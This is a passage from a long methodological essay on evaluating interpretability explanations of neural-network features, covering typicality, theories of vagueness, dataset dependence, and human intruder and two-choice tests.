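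Such a correlation can be very noisy for a single category. Rosch's 1973 lists average six items per category, and with so few items chance often produces a correlation of 0.45 in either direction. Rosch's 1975 lists average 55 items, and with that many the typical chance value is about 0.14. The pattern across many categories is better evidence than the result for any one category, and it shows no consistent agreement with people.

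The more serious limitation is that the sets record only whether a feature is active. Suppose an SAE had features for wings, flight and animals in general, with these invented activations:

| | Wings | Flight | Animal | Jaccard with "bird" | Cosine with "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 5 | 5 | 1 | | |
| "robin" | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| "penguin" | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.58 |

All three words activate the same three features, so the robin and the penguin both have a Jaccard similarity of 1 with the category's name. Their activation strengths, however, clearly differ. If typicality appears in how strongly features respond, comparing only which features are active will miss it. The result therefore counts against the idea that typical members share more active features with the category's name, but it doesn't show whether the activations themselves are graded in a human way.

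The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model by current standards, with an SAE of about 16,000 features. Bolik and colleagues also tested models with up to 27 billion parameters and report broadly consistent trends, so model size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Their test shares the assumption that the category's name is the right point of comparison.

### Is a yellow shovel still a shovel?

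Bolik and colleagues ran a second experiment that depends less on the old typicality ratings. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is no less a shovel, so if each SAE feature represents one property, "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and add some for yellow. They had first confirmed on artificial data with known components that SAEs can behave this way.

They built 200 series of phrases by placing up to five adjectives before a noun, and always measured the features on the noun itself. If F(noun) is the set of features active without adjectives and F(phrase) the set active on the same noun in the longer phrase, the loss is

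R = |F(noun) \ F(phrase)| / |F(noun)|,

where the backslash means "in the first set but not the second". If "shovel" activates 50 features and 20 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", R is 0.4. The measured losses were typically between 20% and 60%. They grew as the team added adjectives, and often also in deeper layers.

Not all of this is a change in meaning. About 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Most of these had values near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. A feature counts as fully lost even if it only slips from just above its threshold to just below it. However, a value near zero shows only where a feature ended up, and some may have been strongly active before.

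Bolik and colleagues consider two further explanations. Adding "yellow" might disturb other features because their directions overlap, but they think this could not explain the size of the loss. Alternatively, a specific feature, such as one for yellow tools, might activate in place of a general one, a problem known as *feature absorption*. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly similar losses, so this is probably not the main cause either.

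Some adjectives affect how well an object fits a human concept. "Yellow" hardly affects whether something is a shovel, but "broken" could make it a worse example of one, and a feature that tracked typicality should then respond less. The experiment included adjectives for condition as well as colour and size, so some of the losses might be legitimate. People's ratings of each phrase would help identify which ones.

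The effect on scoring depends on which features disappear. If the feature explained as "shovels" stops activating on yellow shovels, its precision falls, because those inputs still carry the label. If the lost features represented something about a bare noun in a short sentence, the explanation "shovels" is unaffected. The lost features had slightly lower interpretability scores than the surviving ones, which is weak evidence for the second possibility.

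### What does a model answer when asked?

None of these measurements shows how a model would rate a penguin's typicality as a bird if asked. A model computes its answer through many layers, and the answer need not depend on how close "penguin" lies to "bird" in any one of them. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Such models supply many of the concept labels in interpretability research. The low typicality correlations are therefore no reason to think that these labels fail to reflect typicality.

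Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to score how well a text matched "the Golden Gate Bridge", and compared these graded scores with the feature's activations. They also checked a number of examples by hand. Agreement between the scores and the activations shows that a feature's strength tracks another model's ratings. Whether it also tracks people's ratings depends on how closely the model's intermediate scores match theirs, and people disagree with one another most about intermediate scores.

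High labelling accuracy doesn't show whether machine features have graded structure or whether it matches people's. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model, given a neuron's description, could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text contains few passages that almost fit the description, so a judge that separates stories about the *Titanic* from recipes and tax advice may still differ from people over a story about a ferry.

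The 1978 study suggests a better test. One could ask a model how typical each item is and, separately, whether it belongs to the category, then compare both sets of answers with the students'. The whale would be a useful case because the students' answers to the two questions differed. A model that gave the whale similar scores on both questions would be confusing typicality with membership, and its labels could not show which of the two a feature tracks.

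Asking a model the same question repeatedly would also be informative, as long as the repeats are not treated as answers from different people. If a model answers "yes" all hundred times when asked whether an olive is a fruit, it is more consistent than the students, who often reversed such judgments, and its answers would hide the disagreement among people. If it answers "yes" 60 times, the 60% might match the share of people who agree, or it might only reflect how the model samples words. Distinguishing these would require checking, across many items, whether the model is more uncertain where people disagree more.

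The test items would have to be new, because a model that reproduces the published order of fruits from orange to tomato may have memorized it. Rosch's ratings have been in print since the 1970s, and Shani and colleagues have now released them in machine-readable form.

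## Is it coherent to use human judgments as the ground truth?

Better raters and graded labels can make scores steadier, but they don't answer a more basic objection to scoring features against human judgments:

1. Ground truth has to contain one right answer for each input.
2. People's judgments do not supply a right answer for borderline cases.
3. So people's judgments cannot be the ground truth for any test set that includes borderline cases.

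Step 2 needs care because people also disagree about questions that have an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes *relative* borderline cases, which a better method could settle, from *absolute* ones, which no method could. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and, if still in doubt, try a weight-for-height chart. But if someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, we may know everything about what happened and still be unable to settle whether it was a decapitation. A rug in plain view seems to be an absolute borderline case of furniture, and the argument concerns cases like this.

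Labels chosen by majority vote may contradict each other even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters read a message. One finds it sarcastic and hostile, another only sarcastic, and the third only hostile. Two of the three call the message sarcastic and two call it hostile, but only one would call it "sarcastic and hostile". If a feature's explanation is "sarcastic and hostile remarks", its score could depend on whether the evaluator asked about the whole phrase or about each half.

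List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, prove that other ways of combining judgments have similar trouble. They look for a rule that turns any set of consistent perspectives into one overall verdict and meets these conditions:

- Whatever follows from the sentences that the rule counts as true is also true.
- If all perspectives agree about everything, the verdict agrees with them.
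- The verdict on a sentence depends only on how the perspectives judge that sentence.
- Every perspective can make a difference in some situation.

Only one rule meets all the conditions. It counts a sentence as true if it is true from every perspective, counts it as false if it is false from every perspective, and gives no verdict otherwise. A method that always labels each input yes or no must therefore break at least one condition. The proof assumes that sentences can be negated and joined with "and", so it doesn't apply when an evaluator needs only separate verdicts on separate items. The vote is consistent in that case, but it still shows only which answer is more common.

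### Three accounts of a fuzzy boundary

Philosophers disagree about whether borderline cases have right answers. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists supervaluationism, the epistemic theory and the degree theory of truth among the most popular accounts. Each suggests a different way to score a feature.

The earlier example listed six things from most to least like furniture: chair, lamp, rug, vase, spoon and cucumber. An all-or-nothing feature is active on the first three. If the boundary of "furniture" fell after the lamp, the rug or the vase, the feature's IoU would be 2/3, 1 or 3/4, respectively.

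*Supervaluationism*, which Kamp and Partee used to define degrees of membership, treats all three boundaries as admissible. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), by the philosopher Kit Fine, argues for this view. A vague sentence can be made precise in a way that makes it true or in a way that makes it false. Making a sentence more precise should not change any truth value it already has, so the vague sentence can't have had a truth value. On this view, no further fact selects one of the three scores, and the evaluator should report a range from 0.67 to 1. It is true that the feature's IoU is at least 0.67, because that holds for every admissible boundary, but it is neither true nor false that its IoU is 1.

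According to the *epistemic theory*, "furniture" has exactly one boundary, but nobody knows where it is. Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. If someone knows that a person is a child on a given day, the person must still be a child the next day, or the judgment was right only by luck. Nobody can therefore know which day of childhood is the last. On this theory the feature has a single true IoU, which an evaluator can at best estimate. If the three boundaries are equally likely, the expected IoU is (0.67 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.81.

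This account preserves a ground truth, but it makes people's judgments evidence about the right answer rather than the right answer itself. Some interpretability research already treats judgments this way. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, calls the quantity behind the noisy ratings the "real" concept value. The paper needs this value for a calculation and offers no theory of vagueness.

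*Degree theories* hold that truth comes in degrees, so "a rug is furniture" might be 0.6 true, and the labels should be graded too. Suppose the degrees for the six things are 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. One natural extension of IoU takes the smaller of activation and label for each item, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. This feature scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. An all-or-nothing feature can never score 1 against such labels, though it might under either of the other accounts.

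The choice of account can also affect which feature wins. The table adds two more invented features.

| Active on | Boundary after lamp | Boundary after rug | Boundary after vase | Expected IoU | Graded IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, lamp, rug | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Chair, lamp | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Chair, spoon | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The feature for chairs and spoons comes last wherever the boundary falls, so we can call it the worst match even though the concept is fuzzy. The other two are harder to rank. The three-item feature scores higher on both expected IoU and graded IoU, but the two-item feature is the better match if the boundary falls after the lamp. A supervaluationist would say that neither is determinately better.

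According to *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023), computer scientists mostly model vagueness with fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth, while many philosophers favour some form of supervaluationism. Both accounts have well-known difficulties, as does the epistemic theory. Hampton's objection to the epistemic theory is that nobody can explain how a word like "tall" came to pick out an exact height. If people in Scotland and New Zealand use the word differently, either one country is systematically wrong or each has its own boundary. The same question then arises for smaller and smaller groups, until every speaker has a private boundary. The theory also gives no reason to think the three positions in the example are equally likely.

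Degree theories replace one artificially sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between sentences that are 0.60 true and those that are truer. Their defenders can reply that sharp lines can still model vagueness well, just as a polygon with enough straight sides is a good model of a circle. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends degrees of truth but concedes that the idea has lost favor. Supervaluationists have to specify which boundaries are admissible, and Hampton points out that this means drawing two lines, at the top and bottom of the borderline region, instead of one.

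We can score a feature without settling this dispute. An evaluator can report the range, which requires the fewest assumptions, then add an average or a graded score and state the assumptions behind it.

### Most inputs are clear cases

Someone might accept the whole argument but think it hardly matters, because borderline cases are rare. People agree that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. Psychologists deliberately include borderline items such as sinks and rugs in their lists, but a random sample of photographs or sentences contains few of them. An evaluator could leave out the doubtful inputs and use the rest as ordinary ground truth.

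However, a small share of the inputs can have a large effect on the score. Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs, of which 10 clearly fall under the concept, 9,980 clearly don't, and 10 are borderline. The feature is active on exactly the 10 clear members. Its IoU is 1 if the borderline inputs count as nonmembers and 0.5 if they count as members, even though they make up only 0.1% of the test set. The clear nonmembers affect IoU only if the feature is active on them.

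*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) shows that the accuracy of an estimated IoU depends on how many inputs activate the feature or carry the label. Adding inputs that do neither won't improve the estimate. For a rare concept, even a very large test set may contain only a few relevant inputs.

Human labels can also be unreliable in clear cases. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% even on concepts chosen to be unambiguous, such as "lizard". When a concept is rare, errors at that rate can outnumber its true examples. More careful raters can fix these errors, but not the disagreement over rugs.

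Leaving out the borderline inputs makes it harder to tell rival explanations apart, since they often differ only on those inputs. For example, it is hard to distinguish a feature for furniture from a feature for furnishings without testing rugs and curtains. It is also unclear which inputs to leave out because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the term "borderline case" seems to have borderline cases too.

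### Can the spread of answers be the truth?

If 60% of a population would call a rug furniture, that is a fact one can be right or wrong about. A label of 0.6 then satisfies step 1 of the argument, because each input has one right answer, which is a number. Guerdan and colleagues define their labels this way, relative to a stated population, such as a group of licensed radiologists or everyone in a region who uses a system.

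Hampton warns against treating the share of people who put a thing in a category as the degree to which it belongs there. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, they may all be unsure, or they may be firmly divided, like the raters who judged sports by effort and those who judged them by rules. The 60% looks much like a degree of membership only if everyone is unsure.

Yet Hampton's view is closer to the reply than this warning suggests. When people judge how far something belongs to a category, they may be judging how comfortable they would feel using the word, which depends on how many others they expect to accept it, and those others are making the same guess. If so, there is no correct usage independent of the consensus that everybody could be ignorant of, and the share of people who would say "yes" may be the best available measure of membership.

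The spread of people's answers is a coherent ground truth, but for a narrower claim than it may seem. Explaining a feature as "furniture" then means something like "active to the extent that people in this population would call the thing furniture". A different population or a different way of asking would give a different ground truth. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced yes-or-no answers cannot show how many people found both answers reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option for exactly those people removes the problem.

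Spreads also take a lot of work to measure. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, labels based on a single rating disagreed with the whole population's verdict on 30% of items. Three ratings per item did much better, but a single rating did about as well as three if the question included every option raters needed.

### Treating the activation as the fact

The next reply is to treat the activations, rather than human judgments, as the ground truth, and the labels as predictions of them. Oikarinen and colleagues call this simulation. A feature's activation on a rug is a definite number, whether or not a rug is definitely furniture. Someone who reads the label "furniture" will expect the feature to be active on chairs and inactive on cucumbers, but won't know what to expect for rugs.

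Vague predictions can still be true or false. "It will rain around noon" is true if the rain starts at ten past twelve and false if the day stays dry. If the rain starts at two, people may argue about whether the forecast was right. In the same way, an explanation that uses a fuzzy concept can still be true of a feature, though the fuzziness limits how precise the explanation can be.

Vagueness could protect an explanation from failure. Suppose the word is so vague that the boundary could fall anywhere from just after the chair to just after the spoon. If the feature's own cut-off is anywhere in that range, some admissible boundary will give it an IoU of 1. An evaluator who reported only the best case would therefore favour explanations that rule out very little. Reporting the worst case as well corrects for this, because a vague explanation with a perfect highest IoU will also have a poor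 lowest one. For the feature active on the chair, lamp and rug, the lowest IoU falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when the boundary can move that far.

Being vague is different from being general. "Animal" was a bad explanation for the pets neuron because it also covers bears and flamingos, not because its boundary is unclear.

This reply also changes what evaluators should ask. Crowd workers usually judge whether a concept is present, while OpenAI's method asked for the expected activation. The answers can differ, since a reader might expect a furniture feature to respond to the word "upholstery", although upholstery isn't a piece of furniture. If the explanation is a prediction, evaluators should ask about expected activation. People may disagree about that too, but their disagreement measures how clearly the explanation communicates what the feature does.

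### Who fixes the boundary?

In some applications the human concept is the standard. Suppose a bank wants a feature that detects fraud, or a developer wants one that detects deceit in a model's messages. They want to know how much fraud or deceit the feature misses, not how well the human labels predict its activation, so they treat the labels as the truth and the feature as a prediction.

The share of deceit that a feature misses still depends on where the boundary of deceit is drawn. Suppose a set of messages contains 100 outright lies and 50 statements that mislead by leaving something out, and the feature is active on 95 of the lies and 5 of the omissions. It misses 5% of the deceit if only lies count, and a third if misleading omissions count too.

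Someone has to decide where a vague concept's boundary lies, usually on practical grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we judge a proposed sharpening by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves, because we cannot find out whether it is true. Delia Graff Fara went further, arguing that the boundaries of all vague words depend on the speaker's interests. For example, a dandelion is a weed to someone with a lawn but not to a farmer who grows dandelions for salad or wine. Guerdan and colleagues similarly call the share of "yes" votes needed to classify a comment as toxic "a policy determination".

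Courts sometimes have to decide whether something falls under a fuzzy concept. List and colleagues retell a nineteenth-century case in New York in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The defendant argued that whales are mammals, so whale oil isn't fish oil. The court sided with the inspector because, in everyday usage, sea creatures are fish. The ruling settled whether the defendant owed the fee, and a zoologist could accept it while still holding that whales are mammals.

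The case also shows the problem with the reply, which is that stipulating a boundary can change which concept is being tested. A developer can't make "deceit" mean "outright lies" just by intending it, any more than a speaker can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen". A score based on the narrow rule supports the claim that the feature detects outright lies. If the developer then says that it detects deceit, people who count misleading omissions as deceit will get the wrong idea.

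Someone who has seen the activations could also cheat by putting the boundary of "furniture" right after the rug and reporting an IoU of 1. Evaluators should choose the rule for drawing the boundary before they look at the feature, and publish it with the score. They need an explicit rule because, in the study by Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, telling people the purpose of a classification did not generally make them agree more.

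### One network, two labelled datasets

Even clear labels don't guarantee a stable explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran Network Dissection twice on a network that sorts photographs of places into 365 scene types, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of the Broden dataset. Of the 123 neurons labelled both times, 60 received very different labels.

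Some of the other neurons got closely related labels, such as "runway" and "airplane". But neuron 239 was labeled "pool-table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal, and both labels passed Network Dissection's usual threshold. People rarely confuse horses with pool tables, so fuzzy boundaries can't explain this disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the neuron might respond to several unrelated things, but the label from one dataset usually fell below the threshold when they tested it on the other.

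They suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of images with dogs and 2% of images without. In 10,000 images with Pascal's share of dogs, it would be active on 960 of the 1,200 dog images and 176 others, for an IoU of 0.70. With ADE20k's share, the same neuron would be active on 40 of the 50 dog images and 199 others, for an IoU of 0.16, even though the meaning of "dog" hasn't changed.

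Other kinds of explanation also changed with the dataset. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the network's "hockey arena" output as a weighted combination of concepts, the concepts were grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also used each dataset to find directions in the network that represent concepts such as "ceiling" and "box". The two directions for the same concept were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although each worked well on its own dataset. They recommend choosing a dataset that resembles the network's training data.

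Yan and colleagues later tried to measure this instability. They drew images from a dataset at random, with repeats allowed, until they had a new dataset of the same size, then used it to label the neuron. They repeated this 100 times and reported a set of concepts instead of one explanation, adding the most frequent concepts until the set covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. In their tests, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which gets its labels from a model trained on images and captions.

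This shows how much an explanation depends on which images are in the sample. It can't show what would happen with a different kind of dataset, because every resampled version of Pascal will have dogs in about 12% of its images. *Circuits* are the sets of connections that researchers identify as carrying out a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that they can also change when one resamples the inputs used to find them, and that rewording the prompts changed them less.

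So a score always applies to a feature, an explanation and a collection of inputs taken together. "This neuron detects horses" doesn't mention the inputs, and the results for neuron 239 suggest that it should.

### Two questions that one score runs together

Researchers who compare a feature with human labels may be asking whether an explanation describes the feature correctly or whether the feature corresponds to a human concept. They often use the same number to answer both questions.

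An explanation can be true of a feature that matches no single human concept. Linear Explanations, the method that scored best in the crowdsourced study, can describe a neuron with a formula such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The formula may predict the neuron's activations well even though nobody has a concept with those weights. Explanations that could combine concepts were also more accurate. In the 2025 version of the study, where a model supplied the labels, one variant of the method had an average correlation of 0.18 when limited to one concept per neuron and 0.29 when it could use several (about four on average).

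A high score for a single word doesn't settle the second question either. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray network that supposedly represents lung opacity but really responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If most of the opaque lungs in the test set came from that hospital, the label "lung opacity" would predict the neuron's activations well. The label would be true of the neuron on those images, but the neuron would still not be a concept of lung opacity.

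Low scores are just as ambiguous. If every candidate concept scores badly, the list may be missing a common word for the feature, or there may be no such word. The procedure that Yan and colleagues use guarantees that the reported set is likely to include the right concept, but the proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and fits the neuron better than every other candidate by some margin. These assumptions are reasonable for choosing among explanations, but not for testing whether the feature is a human concept at all, because they presuppose that it is.

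Ramaswamy and colleagues found another reason not to expect machine features to match human concepts. They trained simple classifiers on a network's internal state to see how easily various concepts could be learned from it. The concepts in Broden were mostly harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", although a person might recognise a bathroom by these objects. An explanation built from such concepts may predict when the network will answer "bathroom" without describing how it reaches that answer.

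The argument at the start of this section affects the two questions differently. If we ask whether an explanation is true of a feature, the activations are the ground truth, and human judgments only show what the explanation leads people to expect. Borderline cases then widen the range of possible scores without making the evaluation incoherent. People's judgments become the standard if we ask whether the feature is a human concept, and here the argument does rule out a single set of yes-or-no labels that is correct for every borderline input.

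But a feature doesn't have to match such a list to count as a human concept, since no person matches one either. One could instead ask whether the feature differs from people more than they differ from one another. Suppose one person puts the boundary of furniture after the lamp, another after the rug and a third after the vase. Their pairwise IoUs are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.75, which average 0.64. The feature that is active on the chair, lamp and rug has an average IoU of 0.81 with the three people. On these six items, it agrees with them at least as well as they agree with one another, though it might use a different criterion that would show up on a seventh item.

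## How can a feature be tested without first naming a concept?

Somebody has to suggest the word "furniture" before we can ask whether a feature fits people's concept of furniture. The suggestion may be poor, and some features may have no suitable word. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) call a feature interpretable if people can grasp intuitively what it responds to, and so tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't, even if they can't state its meaning briefly. Researchers can test this by showing people the inputs without an explanation.

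### Finding the odd one out

In an *intruder test*, a judge sees several inputs that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. Paulo and Belrose adapted the idea from a 2009 test in which people looked for a word that didn't belong in a list. Each of their items contains five snippets of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. An item for the return feature might contain "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back", "and a return of responsibility", "the tide rolled back" and "paid for the tickets". A judge who guesses will be right 20% of the time.

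Paulo and Belrose judged items for 56 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Across features, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test correlated 0.84 with the human scores. The human scores correlated only 0.50 with detection scores, which depend on a written explanation.

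The true chance level may be a little above 20%. The researchers marked the tokens that activate the feature and, in the intruder, about the same number of random tokens. Matching the numbers guards against a shortcut like the one Chen found in stored fuzzing runs, where most of the answers could be found by counting marks. But features are often active on several adjacent tokens, and random marks are usually scattered, so the position of the marks could still help. Chen advises trusting a score only if it beats every rule that doesn't use the explanation. The equivalent for an intruder test would be a rule based only on the marks.

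The network determines which snippets count as activating, so nobody has to decide whether a rug is furniture. But the judge will find the intruder only if the other four snippets look alike. Suppose a feature is active on prime numbers and an item consists of 13, 31, 51, 53 and 89. The intruder is 51, which is 3 × 17. Many people would miss it, although "prime number" is one of the most exact concepts they have. A judge can also pick the intruder for the wrong reason. If four snippets come from recipes and the intruder comes from a contract, the contract will stand out whether the feature responds to food or to instructions. A random intruder is also usually far from the concept's boundary, so a furniture feature will do well against snippets about tax law whether or not it is active on rugs.

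### Intruders from another activation level

Intruder tests can also show how a feature's weak activations differ from its strong ones. Paulo and Belrose sorted each feature's activating snippets by strength into ten equal groups and drew each item's four activating snippets from the same group. Human accuracy was 78% for the strongest groups and lower for weaker groups, though still well above chance.

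In a further test, all five snippets activate the feature, and the intruder comes from a different strength group than the other four. If a feature is all-or-nothing, its groups should look alike and accuracy should stay near chance, which is 20%. If it measures a degree of something, distant groups should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and it shouldn't matter which group supplies the intruder. Neither prediction held. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge in this experiment, found a weak intruder among four strong snippets 51% of the time, but a strong intruder among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is below chance.

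An all-or-nothing concept with some stray weak activations could produce this pattern. As an invented example, suppose that every strong snippet fits the concept but only 60% of weak ones do. The judge sorts the five snippets into those that fit and those that don't, picks from the smaller group, and guesses if all five fit. A weak intruder among strong snippets stands out 40% of the time, and guessing brings the accuracy to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%. A strong intruder always fits, so if one or two of the four weak snippets don't, the judge will wrongly pick one of those. The judge can be right only by guessing when all four weak snippets fit, by choosing between two when one fits, or when none does:

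0.2 × 0.6⁴ + 0.5 × (4 × 0.6 × 0.4³) + 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.13.

The example reproduces both results, although nothing in it is graded. The results are therefore not evidence that the features are graded in the way human concepts are, though the example doesn't show that the real features work as it does. A better test would first remove the snippets that don't fit at all, then ask judges to find the weakest of the rest.

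### Choosing between two images

Researchers who study image networks have mostly used a *two-choice test*. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a version with more than 1,900 participants. They saw nine images that strongly activated a feature and nine from the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would give 50%. The study covered 767 features, each a single unit, from nine networks. When the new images were also extreme, people were right about 80% of the time. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve the result.

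The researchers then made the task harder for two networks. They kept the eighteen reference images but took the new ones from less extreme points in the range of activations, starting at the 99th percentile. An image at that level still activates the feature strongly, more than all but about 12,800 of the collection's about 1.28 million images. But accuracy dropped sharply there, and further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

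Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder images might belong to a separate kind of behaviour, which would make the task unfair. They thought not, because the activations tapered off smoothly with no second peak. This is weak evidence, since several overlapping clusters can also add up to a smooth curve. The drop in people's performance could mean that they had the wrong idea of the feature, or that they had the right idea and the weaker images were less typical examples. Asking other people how well each image matches the nine strong ones would help tell these explanations apart. Another test would be to show people two images that both activate the feature, one strongly and one moderately. If people regularly picked the stronger one, the feature's activations would follow an order that people can see.

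Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost around $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the participants with a formula that compares each new image with the most similar of the nine strong ones. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use CLIP to measure, among other things, how clear a feature's top examples are. These methods are cheap, but they rely on another model to determine which images count as similar. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so human vocabulary affects the result even though nobody has named a concept.

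### Neurons compared with learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the two-choice test to find out whether people understand single neurons or learned directions better. In three online experiments, they recruited 481 people and tested 80 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For every neuron they took the 300 images that activated it most and approximated the activations of its whole layer on those images as

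A ≈ ZDᵀ,

where A has a row for each image and a column for each neuron. The columns of D are ten learned directions, known together as a *dictionary*, and Z records how much of each direction every image contains. No entry may be negative. They paired each neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest across its 300 images.

Some items had a shortcut. When the weakly activating images all showed monkeys, for example, people could reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the strongly activating images had in common. For the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones.

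| Network | Images matched by category? | Correct, neurons | Correct, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | no | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the learned directions than with neurons every time. The gap in ResNet50 almost doubled after the matching, so the category shortcut probably didn't cause it. The choice between directions and neurons also affects how networks compare. ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16 with learned directions, but there was no significant difference with neurons. Colin and colleagues say the matching removed only some of the shortcuts. They also learned each dictionary from the images that most activated a single neuron, so the results may not carry over to an SAE trained on a whole layer.

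Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues later measured how much the shortcuts raise scores, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, which give little or no information about the feature. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for another network, ViT-B/32. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants had scored 83% and 80% for the two networks. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet50 and about 26 points above it for ViT-B/32, which reverses the networks' order. But a higher baseline also leaves less room to improve. As a share of the possible gain, the results are (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.58 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 0.57, which are so close that they don't establish that either network is easier to understand.

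### Pointing at what activates the feature

To avoid such shortcuts, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses a task in which people can't find the answer by eliminating a wrong one. Participants study the images that activate a feature most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it is active, and then click where they expect it to be active in a new image. A click on a spot of average activation scores 50 out of 100, the chance level, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. In a separate task, people describe the feature in their own words.

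Across six networks, the median click score ranged from 71 to 86. People can sometimes point to the right place without being able to describe what is there, so a feature can score well even if they have no word for it. The score also partly reflects activation strength, because a click can land on a strong, middling or weak spot. The heatmaps are estimates, but producing them with a second method left the broad order of the networks unchanged.

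The click test still depends on what people see as similar. Networks that agreed more with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, tended to get better click scores. The correlation was 0.84 on one set of similarity judgments and 0.71 on another, though with only six networks the second could be due to chance. If a network groups images in a way that people can't see, its features will score badly however consistent they are.

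### Changing the feature and measuring the effect

Researchers can also test how a feature changes the model's output. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a model writes texts while the researchers amplify one of its features. A judge model then tries to identify those texts using an explanation of the feature. The feature's effect doesn't depend on what anyone calls it, but the score still depends on whether the judge matches the texts to the explanation.

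Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's role from the model's weights, so they need neither an explanation of the feature nor a collection of texts. An active SAE feature adds a fixed direction d, scaled by its activation, to the model's internal state. The model scores each possible next token t by multiplying its final state by a list of weights u_t. If we ignore a rescaling step, the product d·u_t therefore measures how strongly the feature favours that token. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the ten most favoured tokens include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

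Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the tokens it promotes have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and most of the effect falls on a few of them. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models met all three criteria. That figure depends on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of each measure in one layer. In that layer, an eighth of the features would pass if the three measures were unrelated, and half would pass if they always agreed. The spelling criterion also favours variants of one word. A feature that promoted "chair", "table" and "desk" might fail it, although people would call it a furniture feature.

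Liu and Deng checked these readings by setting a feature to zero while the model processed a text and measuring how much the score of the feature's most favoured token changed. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that was active at the same place and had a direction of the same length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This confirms that the weights predict what the feature does to the output. The test does not show whether the favoured tokens form a sensible group, which the researchers relied on a language model to judge.

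Some features have roles that no everyday word describes. Language models use *attention* to move information between positions in a text. Each position has a query and a key, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. Liu and Deng multiplied one feature's contribution to the query by another's contribution to the key, and found features that direct nearly all of a position's attention to a few other positions. At the median, removing one of these features changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature.

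We could describe such a feature as "makes the model look for positions where feature 812 is active". This avoids human categories until someone asks what feature 812 does. If the answer is a list such as "freezer, ice, chilled", readers have to decide whether the feature concerns cold, refrigeration or food storage, and they may disagree about that too.

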